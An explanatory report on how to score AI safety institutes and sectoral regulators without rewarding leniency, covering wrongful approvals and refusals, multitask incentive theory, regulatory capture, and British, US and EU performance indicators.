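# Measuring how well AI regulators perform without rewarding leniency

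## Regulator performance, leniency and capture

A regulator is a public body with legal power to license, inspect or fine firms, or to ban what they sell. Most are sectoral regulators, which oversee one field, such as medicines, banking or aviation, and now also oversee the artificial intelligence (AI) that firms in that field use. Since 2023 governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, usually without power to block a release. Ministries, parliaments and auditors want to know how well all these bodies perform. The easiest figures to get are how quickly a regulator makes decisions and how satisfied firms are with their treatment.

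Both figures can improve when the regulator is lenient, meaning that it decides in a firm's favour where the evidence and the rules do not support doing so. A high approval rate does not prove leniency, since a regulator that receives mostly sound applications ought to approve most of them. A regulator that rejects good products for fear of blame also harms the public, and a badly designed score can reward that just as easily.

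### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

People who assess public bodies sort what they can measure into inputs (what a body has to work with), activities (what its staff do), outputs (what the work produces) and outcomes (what then changes in the world). Britain's institute, founded in November 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute, lists £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff among its resources, which are inputs. Testing a model before the developer releases it is an activity. The output is a set of findings, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The outcome would be fewer frauds and break-ins committed with a model's help, because a developer fixed a weakness that the testers had reported.

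The staff have less control at each step along that chain. They decide how much testing to do, but the developer decides whether to act on a finding, and whether anyone is then harmed also depends on attackers, users and chance. Outcome measures are therefore the least useful for judging who deserves the credit, although they come closest to what the public cares about. Counts of outputs are easier to attribute to the staff but further from what the public cares about.

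A throughput measure, meaning a count of decisions or the share made within a time limit, is a simple measure of output. A satisfaction score, meaning a rating of the regulator by the people or firms that deal with it, fits none of the four categories well. It records their opinion of the regulator's activities and outputs, and the firms have a financial stake in those outputs.

### Why an institute and a regulator need separate scorecards

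The AI Security Institute describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. techUK (2024), the trade association of British technology firms, explained that the institute is not a regulator and that it offers its tests as early warnings of harm, not as certification that a system is "safe" or "unsafe". The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, relies on the goodwill of the leading labs. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers of access, and of the power to stop, among the gaps in the British system. That may change, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion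 to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

A score means something different for a regulator than for an institute because their powers differ. A regulator makes binding decisions, and an assessor can later check how many were right. An institute makes no binding decisions, so its errors are missed hazards and false alarms. If a developer releases a dangerous model against the institute's advice, the institute has not failed.

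Access matters even more. Suppose a ministry scores a regulator that can demand entry and an institute that must ask for it on the number of products each examines. The regulator's count partly reflects its diligence, while the institute's also depends on how much the labs like dealing with it. A lab that dislikes a harsh finding can lower the institute's count next year by declining to share its next model.

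Delays also have different effects. When a regulator must approve a product before sale, a delay keeps the product off the market, which hurts the firm. When an institute is slow, the model is usually released before testing is finished, which puts the public at risk. A common deadline target would treat these two different failures as one.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A regulator that decides whether products may go on sale can make two errors.

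| | Product should go ahead | Product should be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator approves** | Right decision | **Wrongful approval:** the public suffers a harm that the regulator could have prevented |
| **Regulator refuses** | **Wrongful refusal:** the public goes without a benefit and the firm loses its sales | Right decision |

Given the same evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals, and a looser standard does the reverse. Only better scrutiny, which separates sound products from unsound ones more accurately, can reduce both.

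Wrongful refusals are easier to notice than wrongful approvals. A firm learns of a refusal the day it happens, knows what it will cost, and can appeal or have its staff object publicly. A wrongful approval draws no complaint that day because the firm got what it wanted. The harm comes later, to people who do not know one another, and someone has to trace it to the product before anyone considers the regulator's role.

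Harm can sometimes be traced back to a wrongful approval. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes how thalidomide caused birth defects and deaths in the thousands because standards for testing drugs before release were too weak. Those injuries were severe and unusual enough for doctors to notice a pattern. But if an AI tool for reading scans misses slightly more tumours than a radiologist would, each missed tumour looks like ordinary bad luck. Only a statistical comparison would reveal the pattern, and if nobody runs one, the wrongful approval can stay hidden for good.

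Wrongful refusals also harm people who don't complain, because patients whom a refused tool would have helped never find out. But the refused firm objects immediately, and in arguing for its own interests it also argues for theirs. Nobody does this for the future victims of a wrongful approval, so an assessor who relies on complaints will hear mostly about wrongful refusals.

### The approve-all and refuse-all checks

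Evaluators can catch many bad measures before collecting data by asking whether the score would rise if the regulator approved everything (the approve-all check) or refused everything (the refuse-all check). A measure whose score would rise in either case rewards decisions regardless of their merits.

| Measure | If the regulator approves everything | If the regulator refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
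| Satisfaction score from applicant firms | Rises | Falls |
| Share of decisions made within the time limit | Rises | Rises |
| Harm from approved products (less is better) | Worsens, perhaps years later | Improves, to zero |

The satisfaction score fails as expected. The time limit fails both checks, because a regulator can meet it by approving everything or refusing everything without review. In practice, a deadline pushes staff towards whichever decision takes less work. If a refusal needs written reasons that will survive an appeal and an approval needs only a signature, hurried staff will approve. They will refuse if an approval needs a complete file and a refusal needs just a form letter. An assessor has to look at the paperwork each decision requires to know which way the deadline pushes.

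Counting harm passes the approve-all check in principle, but it can fail in practice if the ministry scores the regulator every year and the harm takes five years to appear. It fails the refuse-all check even in principle, because a regulator that refuses every product would have no harm counted against it.

Scoring regulators by the share of their decisions that are correct can also reward leniency when serious faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications contain a serious fault. A careful regulator catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly refuses 95 of the 950 sound applications. It makes 105 mistakes, so 89.5% of its decisions are correct. A regulator that approves everything makes only 50 mistakes and scores 95%.

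Reporting wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately shows how the careful regulator differs from one that approves everything. The careful regulator passes 20% of the faulty products and refuses 10% of the sound ones, while the other passes 100% of the faulty products and refuses no sound ones. Combining the two errors into a single number requires deciding how bad one is relative to the other. If a wrongful approval does ten times the damage of a wrongful refusal, the careful regulator's mistakes add up to 195 units of damage, against 500 for approving everything and 950 for refusing everything. The choice of ten is a political judgement, and legislators are better placed to make it than whoever designs the measure.

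Both checks are easy to pass. The number of hours of staff training would pass them, for example, but it doesn't measure the quality of decisions. The checks also test only the extremes, while real regulators tend to drift gradually.

### How a target shifts effort

The slide has a standard explanation in economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They start with the example of paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test results. Critics had argued that teachers paid this way would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no test captured. Older economic models could not represent this problem because the worker in them had a single task, and only the amount of effort could vary.

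Their simplest case concerns a building contractor. The contractor divides attention between t₁, care over detail, which the homeowner cannot measure, and t₂, finishing on time, which the homeowner can. Three assumptions do the work:

- The effort costs the contractor C(t₁ + t₂), so that only the total matters and an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other.
- Up to some total the contractor works willingly, without any bonus.
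- The value to the homeowner, B(t₁, t₂), rises with both kinds of attention but is zero when t₁ is zero. A punctual kitchen with no care in it is worthless.

The homeowner pays a fixed sum plus α times the measured timeliness. If α is zero, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will split the hours they are willing to work however the homeowner asks, including in the best way. If α is even slightly above zero, every hour moved from care to timeliness raises the contractor's pay and takes no extra effort, so care falls to zero and the job loses its value. A negative α is no better, because it eliminates timeliness and discourages work. The best contract therefore includes no bonus for timeliness, even when timeliness is valuable and easy to measure.

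That stark result depends on the two tasks competing for exactly the same effort. In a more general version Holmstrom and Milgrom let the tasks interact in other ways. With t₂ still the measured task, the best bonus, so long as both tasks get some effort, is

α = (B₂ − B₁ · C₁₂/C₁₁) / (1 + rσ² · (C₂₂ − C₁₂²/C₁₁))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The most important term is C₁₂, the amount by which more work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the numerator becomes the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. When effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus goes up. Whether a speed target does damage therefore depends on whether fast decisions reduce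 scrutiny or come from something that also helps scrutiny, such as better-organised evidence.

In a hypothetical example, speed and scrutiny compete for a regulator's staff time. The regulator has 100 staff-days to review 50 applications for AI medical devices, 10 of which have a serious hidden fault. Each staff-day spent on speed (chasing documents, drafting decisions) raises the share of applications decided on time by one percentage point. Each staff-day spent on scrutiny (rerunning tests, examining the firm's data) raises the share of hidden faults found by one percentage point. The example treats the value to the public as the two shares multiplied together, because a decision is worth little if it is unsound or never arrives.

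| Staff-days on speed / scrutiny | Decided on time, of 50 | Faults missed, of 10 | Value to the public, against the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 25 | 5 | 100% |
| 70 / 30 | 35 | 7 | 84% |
| 90 / 10 | 45 | 9 | 36% |
| 100 / 0 | 50 | 10 | 0% |

If the ministry looks only at the on-time column, the team's score rises with each day it moves from scrutiny to speed. From the top row to the bottom, the score and the number of missed faults both double, while the value to the public falls to zero. The decline is easy to miss at first because moving 20 days to speed raises the score by two fifths and reduces the value by only 16%. If the ministry scored only faults found, it would push the team to spend 100 days on scrutiny and make no decisions on time.

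Real teams would keep more scrutiny than the bottom row shows, because of professional pride and fear of scandal. Regulators also seldom tie staff pay to a score. But budgets, promotions and a minister's approval can have the same effect as α. Statutory deadlines for drug review create the same incentive, and lives depend on the part of that work that isn't measured.

Besides dropping the reward for speed, a regulator could divide jobs differently. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does better to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A regulator might therefore separate intake from review and judge only the intake office on speed. The remaining option is to measure scrutiny, for instance with a planted-fault test, in which an assessor gives the regulator a case containing a deliberate fault and sees whether the staff find it.

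### Leniency with and without capture

The staff in that example were lenient because of a target, not because a firm pressured them, and leniency can have other innocent causes. An overloaded team checks less. An inspector may hesitate to close a plant that employs half the town. Officials may try to give good service to the wrong people, as when the US Federal Aviation Administration treated airlines as its customers. One policy expert told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, that rules can go unenforced, sometimes for ten years, because enforcers do not understand what is happening and lack the capacity to act. The expert's example was racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook.

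Discussions of lenient regulators tend to go straight to capture, in which an industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His paper *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He listed what an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Control of entry was his favourite example. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

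Stigler also tried to test the theory with data. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with the railways. He found looser limits where farms owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks were little threat to railways over long distances) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks.

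In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler's article never contains the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have identified it with the idea ever since. The regulators Stigler described were severe towards newcomers, to the benefit of existing firms. A captured regulator of this type might therefore have a high refusal rate.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give the other pattern a name, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. They think that most complaints about capture in recent decades concern this kind. They are also much harder to convince than Stigler was. He proposed to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects, by looking at who gains. Carpenter and Moss object that every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will always find some.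 An industry may benefit by coincidence, through a mistake, through bureaucratic drift, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They count something as capture only when regulation moves consistently or repeatedly towards the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A claim of capture then has to supply three things:

1. an account of the public interest definite enough for others to show that it is wrong;
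2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry, taken with that aim and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, the closest in American history, but even there they find the third point hard to prove. They accept that so strict a test will miss some real capture, but judge that casual accusations are currently the bigger problem. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced.

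The first requirement, identifying the public interest, is harder to meet for AI. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works for medicines, but statutes offer less guidance where legislators have not yet settled what AI regulation is for. Wei and colleagues asked their experts to name the goals of regulating general-purpose AI and collected 14 different ones.

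Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without any bargain or threat, and may not realize it. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in a chapter of the Carpenter and Moss volume. Wei and colleagues divide it into three channels: group identity (officials see themselves as the same sort of people as those they regulate), relationship networks, and status (officials defer to people they regard as smarter or more prestigious). Carpenter and Moss apply the same three-part test to cultural capture, and require evidence that firms deliberately tried to shape prevailing opinion for their own gain. Under this test, an inspector who absorbs the industry's view over years of friendly site visits, without anyone planning it, is lenient but not captured.

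An assessor can establish that a regulator is lenient by comparing its decisions with the evidence and the rules, without knowing anyone's motives. Proving capture requires correspondence, meeting records and some explanation of what caused the leniency. That investigation can wait until leniency has been established. It matters for choosing a remedy, because hiring more staff can reduce a backlog but will not stop lobbying.

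### Early evidence on AI

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to rapid innovation, the gap in knowledge between firms and officials, and the concentration of resources in a few companies as reasons to expect capture in AI regulation. The pressure on regulators need not all come from AI firms, or all favour leniency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools and universities, healthcare, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens and who might try to sway a central regulator. Some of them could plausibly ask for refusals.

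There is less direct evidence. The study by Wei and colleagues, whose lead author was a fellow at the research organisation RAND, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, dinners) in 13, influence over academic research in 10, the management of information in 9, and industry's status and its influence over the media in 7 each.

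Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none; only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, which had been Stigler's main concern. Most did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was in a state of capture. The counts show what a small group of informed people recognised from a list, so they are a fair guide to where to look but don't measure how much influence succeeded. The experts also said little about lax enforcement, probably because, as Wei and colleagues remark, no rules for general-purpose AI were then being enforced in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

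Later work has searched more widely for capture without settling the question. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, often alongside the argument that regulation stifles innovation. They call the situation an emergency, but their data do not support so strong a claim. They say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and press coverage of summits will be full of lobbying whether or not the lobbying works.

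Legal scholars have worried that firms swamp regulators with technical material until only the firms can follow the argument. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is somewhat reassuring about written comments, and it fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But the study left out supplementary attachments, where large amounts of material might well accumulate, and it did not cover private meetings, which produce no public comments.

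Drawing on the interviews, Wei and colleagues describe how companies set the agenda by choosing the metrics for safety, fairness or the prevention of harm, which are often misleading proxies for the harms in question. One AI ethics researcher complained that firms present demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of AI ethics, when it is only a very small part of the problem. A regulator that adopts such a metric can enforce it strictly and meet every deadline while leaving the larger harms unaddressed, and a scorecard built on the same metric would not record this as leniency.

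## What AI safety institutes and regulators are scored on now

Anyone designing a scorecard should first list the measures a body is already scored on and sort them by type. Britain is a good place to begin because its government publishes figures for 16 regulators in one document and reports separately on the AI Security Institute.

### The AI Security Institute's annual figures

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) comes closest to a scorecard for the institute. In it, the department's most senior official says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* and grown to over 100 technical staff. The official also describes Inspect, the institute's open-source software for testing models, as an international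 reference point. The department has budgeted £240 million for the institute over the four years to 2029–30.

| Figure or achievement | Kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 models tested | Activity | How thorough the tests were, which models the testers never saw, what the developers then fixed |
| Access agreements | Input | How early the access comes, how deep it goes, whether the institute may publish what it finds |
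| Over 100 technical staff; £240 million | Input | Whether the staff work on the most serious risks |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Output | Whether its estimates prove accurate |
| Wide use of Inspect | Outcome, of a limited sort | Whether the institute itself uses the software well |

Ministers are most likely to quote the number of models tested. But a two-day check and a three-month investigation each add one to that number, so the institute could double it by testing each model half as thoroughly. In the short run, the institute can't raise the number by approving every model, since favourable and damning reports count equally, but later counts still depend on the labs' goodwill.

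Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety non-profits across the globe have adopted the institute's evaluation tools. Inspect's popularity with these groups is useful evidence about the institute's performance because they chose the tools voluntarily and gain nothing if the institute goes easy on a lab.

An assessor could also check how well the institute's published estimates have held up. For example, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models (which anyone can download) were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Other laboratories can repeat that comparison. If the institute's estimates regularly erred in the same direction, the assessor would learn something about its judgement that they couldn't learn from the number of models it tested.

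The department also tracks 12 key indicators of its progress. Six concern growth, such as spending on research and the number of new start-ups worth over $1 billion. The institute's work comes under a different goal, "technology you can trust", which has a single indicator: the share of adults who say they met potentially harmful content or behaviour online in a four-week period. The figures come from Ofcom, the communications regulator, which asks about roughly 50 types of harm. In four surveys between 2022 and 2025, the share stayed between 63% and 68%.

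This is an outcome measure, but of Ofcom's work rather than the institute's. Ofcom enforces online safety law, while the institute studies what advanced models can do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. The indicator would probably not change if the institute closed or if it helped to prevent a catastrophe. Even as a measure of online harm, it needs careful interpretation, because the survey has added categories over time, which the department says explains part of the increase since 2021.

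The department's register of principal risks has a similar gap. None of its ten entries at the end of March 2026 named advanced AI, though they included the failure of a research university and long outages of public websites.

In October, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. The published figures are of little help in answering that question. They show that the institute has money, staff and access, and that it is busy. The government reorganised its departments in 2026, which gives the institute's new overseers a chance to choose a more relevant indicator. The institute's work has also moved close to national security. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was a joint announcement with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre.

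### Counting the indicators for British regulators

Sectoral regulators are scored more systematically. In March 2025 the Treasury published an Action Plan to make regulators support growth and take more risk, and to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by a quarter. The Department for Business and Trade's *Regulator dashboard*, launched that October as part of the plan, gathers the key performance indicators of 16 regulators.

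The table below sorts the indicators for five of the regulators in the May 2026 edition of the UK government's *Key Regulator KPIs*: the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA); the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which covers workplaces. Each separately reported line counts as one indicator. The FCA's total is high partly because it splits its authorisation times by type of firm.

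| Regulator | Speed | Volume | Opinion or awareness | Checks and follow-up | Internal matters and projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 17 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| FCA | 44 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 56 |
| MHRA | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| ICO | 13 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| HSE | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| **All five** | **90** | **13** | **18** | **4** | **14** | **139** |

Nearly two-thirds of the 139 indicators measure speed, and none counts harm to the public. No indicator for any of the 16 regulators concerns AI.

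Roughly half of the speed indicators time decisions on applications, and these fail both the approve-all and the refuse-all check, for the reasons given earlier. The MHRA's wording is at least even-handed, since it aims to "grant, vary or refuse" 95% of manufacturing and distribution authorisations on time. It managed 98% over the year, but that figure doesn't show how many authorisations it granted or how many it should have granted.

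In the last quarter reported, the FCA met its deadline for every decision on new firms seeking limited permission to offer credit, but for only 61.5% of decisions on firms selling investments to consumers, against a target of 95%. The second team may be short of staff, or it may also be checking harder because these firms will handle people's savings, but its score on the dashboard would be equally bad in either case.

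Other speed indicators are much less troubling, because the person waiting is a member of the public and not an applicant firm. For example, the ICO aims to answer 90% of complaints about the misuse of personal data within six months, and in one year the share it answered in time fell from 98% to 52%. Something clearly went wrong, regardless of any concern about leniency, and the dashboard usefully makes that easy to see. The same goes for the MHRA's target of processing 90% of adverse incident reports within 24 hours.

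The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, stops the clock on some applications while it waits for a firm to answer questions. This safeguard lets staff ask awkward questions without missing the deadline, but it also means the published times understate how long firms wait.

Of the 18 indicators of opinion or awareness, 13 measure the views of firms, pilots and others the regulator oversees or advises. The wording of the question matters a good deal. The ICO asks organisations whether it is clear about what the law requires, and 74% agree. An organisation that has just lost a case could honestly say yes. The ICO also asks whether its work reduces the cost of complying, and 34% agree. That figure might well rise if the ICO stopped enforcing the law.

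Volume indicators measure how much work a regulator does. HSE carried out 14,927 inspections against a plan of 14,000, but that count doesn't show what the inspectors found or whether employers fixed any problems. HSE also delivered 239 permissions for biocides (chemicals such as disinfectants and rat poison) against a plan of 115. This kind of target fails the approve-all check if it counts only granted permissions.

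### Approvals without refusals

A rising number of approvals is hard to interpret, as the CAA's drone figures show. Operators who want to fly in riskier ways must send the CAA a detailed risk assessment. In three successive quarters it received 36, 44 and 62 such applications and approved 5, 8 and 18. Approvals rose from 14% to 29% of the applications received in the same quarter, although some approvals will relate to earlier applications. Operators may have learned to write better applications, or the CAA may have cleared a backlog or lowered its standard. To choose between these explanations, an assessor would need the number of refusals, the reasons for them, and a sample of the files.

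The UK government's *Growth Goals 26/27*, a set of objectives for the same regulators, calls for the CAA to take an approach to drones that "maximises the likelihood of approvals". Read charitably, this means helping operators to meet the existing standard, and the same sentence does mention helping them to navigate the requirements. But lowering the standard would also make approvals more likely. A safer goal would be to raise the share of applications that meet an unchanged standard at the first attempt.

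The PRA does publish refusals. In the year to February 2026 it closed 1,259 applications from new firms and for senior managers. It refused none, and applicants withdrew 32. The lack of refusals is not enough to show that the PRA approves everything, because firms have a strong reason to prepare carefully and to put forward managers who will pass. A withdrawal can also be a refusal in effect, if staff let the firm know that its application is going to fail. The PRA counts a withdrawn application as closed, so persuading a weak applicant to withdraw quickly would help it meet its deadline just as approving the application would.

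Nobody seems to check the figures very closely. In the PRA's insurance table, a line with no late cases shows 99% compliance, and the next line, with two late cases, shows 100%. Someone has probably swapped the two percentages. The error is trivial, but an independent check would have caught it.

### The outcome measures that do appear

Some of the 16 regulators do report on results outside their own organisations. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) publishes the share of raw drinking milk samples that fail because of harmful bacteria. In the latest quarter, 7% failed in England and Wales, and the FSA's ambition is zero. The Environment Agency reports that it brought 76% of the relevant sewage sites back into compliance, against a target of 90%. The Competition and Markets Authority estimates that consumers gain £24.50 for every £1 it costs the taxpayer, and its target is £10.

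The milk figure is particularly good because it depends on bacteria, so inspectors cannot improve it by being lenient with farmers. The agency's other headline figure is that 96.9% of food businesses have a hygiene rating of 3 or more out of 5. Council inspectors award those ratings, so the figure would rise if kitchens became cleaner, but also if inspectors became more generous. Only the milk figure passes the approve-all check, although both look like outcome measures. Like other counts of harm, it fails the refuse-all check, because a ban on raw milk would leave nothing to sample.

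Of the five regulators in the table, the ICO comes closest. It reports how often the ombudsman upholds complaints against it (never, in the latest quarter), how often a tribunal sides with it on freedom of information (77% of hearings), and whether organisations accept and act on its audit recommendations (98% and 99%). The ombudsman and tribunal figures are valuable because an independent body has reviewed the ICO's conduct or decisions, but they cover only cases that someone chose to contest. The audit figures are weaker because organisations will readily accept undemanding recommendations.

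HSE's page is disappointing by comparison. One heading is about maintaining Britain's record as one of the safest countries to work in, but all four indicators beneath it measure whether HSE finished assessments and investigations on time. HSE publishes statistics on workplace deaths elsewhere, so leaving them off this dashboard was a choice. A possible reason appears in a note on Ofcom's page, which explains that the business department picked Ofcom's figures as "performance indicators for service delivery and therefore supporting growth". Natural England's page likewise identifies customer service standards as the most relevant of its indicators for regulatory performance.

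The growth goals do mention AI, as something to use or encourage. The CAA is to pilot AI in its own work and give the industry initial guidance on AI in aviation by the end of 2026–27. HSE is to explain how safety law applies to AI and robots, and to contribute to benchmarks for their use. The MHRA is to finish early versions of three AI tools for its own staff. These projects are sensible, but a regulator could complete them all without finding out whether AI had injured anyone. The FSA has a better goal, which is to provide evidence by March 2027 that AI has helped it spot food incidents sooner and recall unsafe food more effectively.

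### The government's case

Ministers have good reasons to care about delay and burden. In the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), only 41% of businesses surveyed in 2024 trusted regulatory advice and only 36% could easily find guidance, both lower than in 2022. More than four in ten innovative firms reported barriers. A slow regulator can put a small company out of business even if its product is safe, and patients are worse off when a good medicine arrives late. Before the dashboard, an MP who wanted to compare regulators had to search through separate reports.

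In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) argue more generally that rules pile up because governments are under constant pressure to regulate, while the cost falls on firms, consumers and public services, outside the budget of the department that writes the rule. The smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized firms do. If Kingman and Vadera are right, regulation in Britain errs by default towards needless severity, and a dashboard that pushes towards leniency would restore some balance.

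The argument is serious, but it mainly concerns which rules exist, and ministers and Parliament largely control that. It gives much less support to scoring regulators on how quickly they apply the rules. A government can repeal a pointless rule and still want its regulators to apply the remaining ones carefully. A deadline also puts the same pressure on vital checks as on pointless ones.

The measures almost all favour business, although the government says in nearly every document on the subject that it wants to keep essential protections. The department asks regulators to test with businesses whether their indicators are relevant and accurate. It does not ask them to consult patients, passengers or injured workers, though anyone may email comments. The UK government's *The Growth Duty Performance Framework* refers to a better service for regulators' "customers", a term that has caused problems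 in aviation. Under the UK government's *Regulator sponsorship charter*, departments should hold regulators to account for delivering growth goals, including through twice-yearly ministerial reviews.

### What the auditors found missing

The Action Plan is meant to make regulators less averse to risk, but *Regulating for growth* (National Audit Office, January 2026) found that the Treasury and the business department had not asked other departments to state their risk appetite, meaning how much additional risk of harm they will accept in return for growth. The report uses mortgages as an example. If a regulator relaxes the test of whether borrowers can afford their repayments, more people will buy homes and more will lose them, so somebody has to decide how many repossessions are tolerable.

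Without that decision, an assessor cannot tell which of two regulators is doing better. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the careful regulator came out far ahead of the one that approves everything, but only because a wrongful approval counted as ten times as damaging as a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful approval is only twice as damaging, the careful regulator causes 115 units of damage and the indiscriminate one causes 100. The ranking reverses at a ratio of about 2.4. A minister who asks regulators to take more risk without giving a figure or principle leaves them to guess the ratio, and their guesses will differ.

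The auditors acknowledge some progress. The FCA and the energy regulator, Ofgem, are developing frameworks to show how their work serves several objectives. The two lead departments have begun an analytical framework to show how regulation contributes to growth. These frameworks could prompt a discussion of risk appetite, but none is a statement of it.

The discussion could take a while, judging by the growth duty, which since 2017 has obliged certain regulators to "have regard" to economic growth. The National Audit Office found that the business department had no definitive list of the regulators it applied to and no mandatory reporting. When the department asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 regulators replied. In the auditors' survey of 56 regulators, 71% said they had taken specific steps to carry out the duty, such as adding growth to their impact assessments. Nobody knows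 whether any of this produced growth, because the departments lack the data.

It now plans to strengthen the duty through a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would require regulators to actively support growth alongside their core responsibilities and to report on it. The bill would also allow temporary rule changes so that firms can try out new products, including in an "AI Growth Lab". These trials could produce excellent evidence about harm, provided someone defines in advance what counts as a failed trial. If the only published result is the number of products that reach the market, the lab will have the same defect as the drone figures.

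Parliament and the government's watchdog have found weaknesses in the follow-up. Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026) reports that the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, saw no "robust plan" for cutting the burden on business. Departments are also behind with legally required reviews of whether existing rules work. *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (Gibson, 2026) counts 40 overdue, down from 47 in May. Gibson, who chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, an official watchdog, presents the reviews partly as a way to find excessive burdens, but they would work equally well for finding rules that are too weak. Ministers currently receive quarterly figures on how promptly the CAA licenses pilots, but lack reviews of whether some regulations have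 achieved their purpose.

### The United States and the European Union

The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and had changed its name again, to CAISSI, by October 2026. When the Commerce Department announced the 2025 change, it made the institute the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An institute with both duties has to look for faults in American models and defend their makers abroad, and an assessor should score the two jobs separately.

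In August 2026 the US government finalised a framework for the voluntary testing of models but did not disclose it. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one, so any count of tests is almost meaningless to them. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train a model to pass. But it could still publish how many models it tested, how long each test lasted, how many serious weaknesses the testers reported and how many of those the developers fixed before release.

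The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a full regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

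Complaints about the office's pace should take into account that the Act itself is slow. The rules for developers applied a year before the power to fine them, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A low number of fines in the first months would therefore be weak evidence of leniency. The number of fines would also be a poor target later. It passes the approve-all check, since an office that overlooks every breach will fine nobody, but an office could raise it by fining firms over trifles. More useful measures would be how many serious problems the office learned of, how long it took to act on each, and what the developer changed as a result.

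### Rating a law and rating a regulator

Frameworks that score national AI regulation rate countries on their statutes and policies, with credit for provisions such as mandatory testing or the power to fine. These scores are useful for comparing what governments have promised, but they reveal little about how well officials do their jobs.

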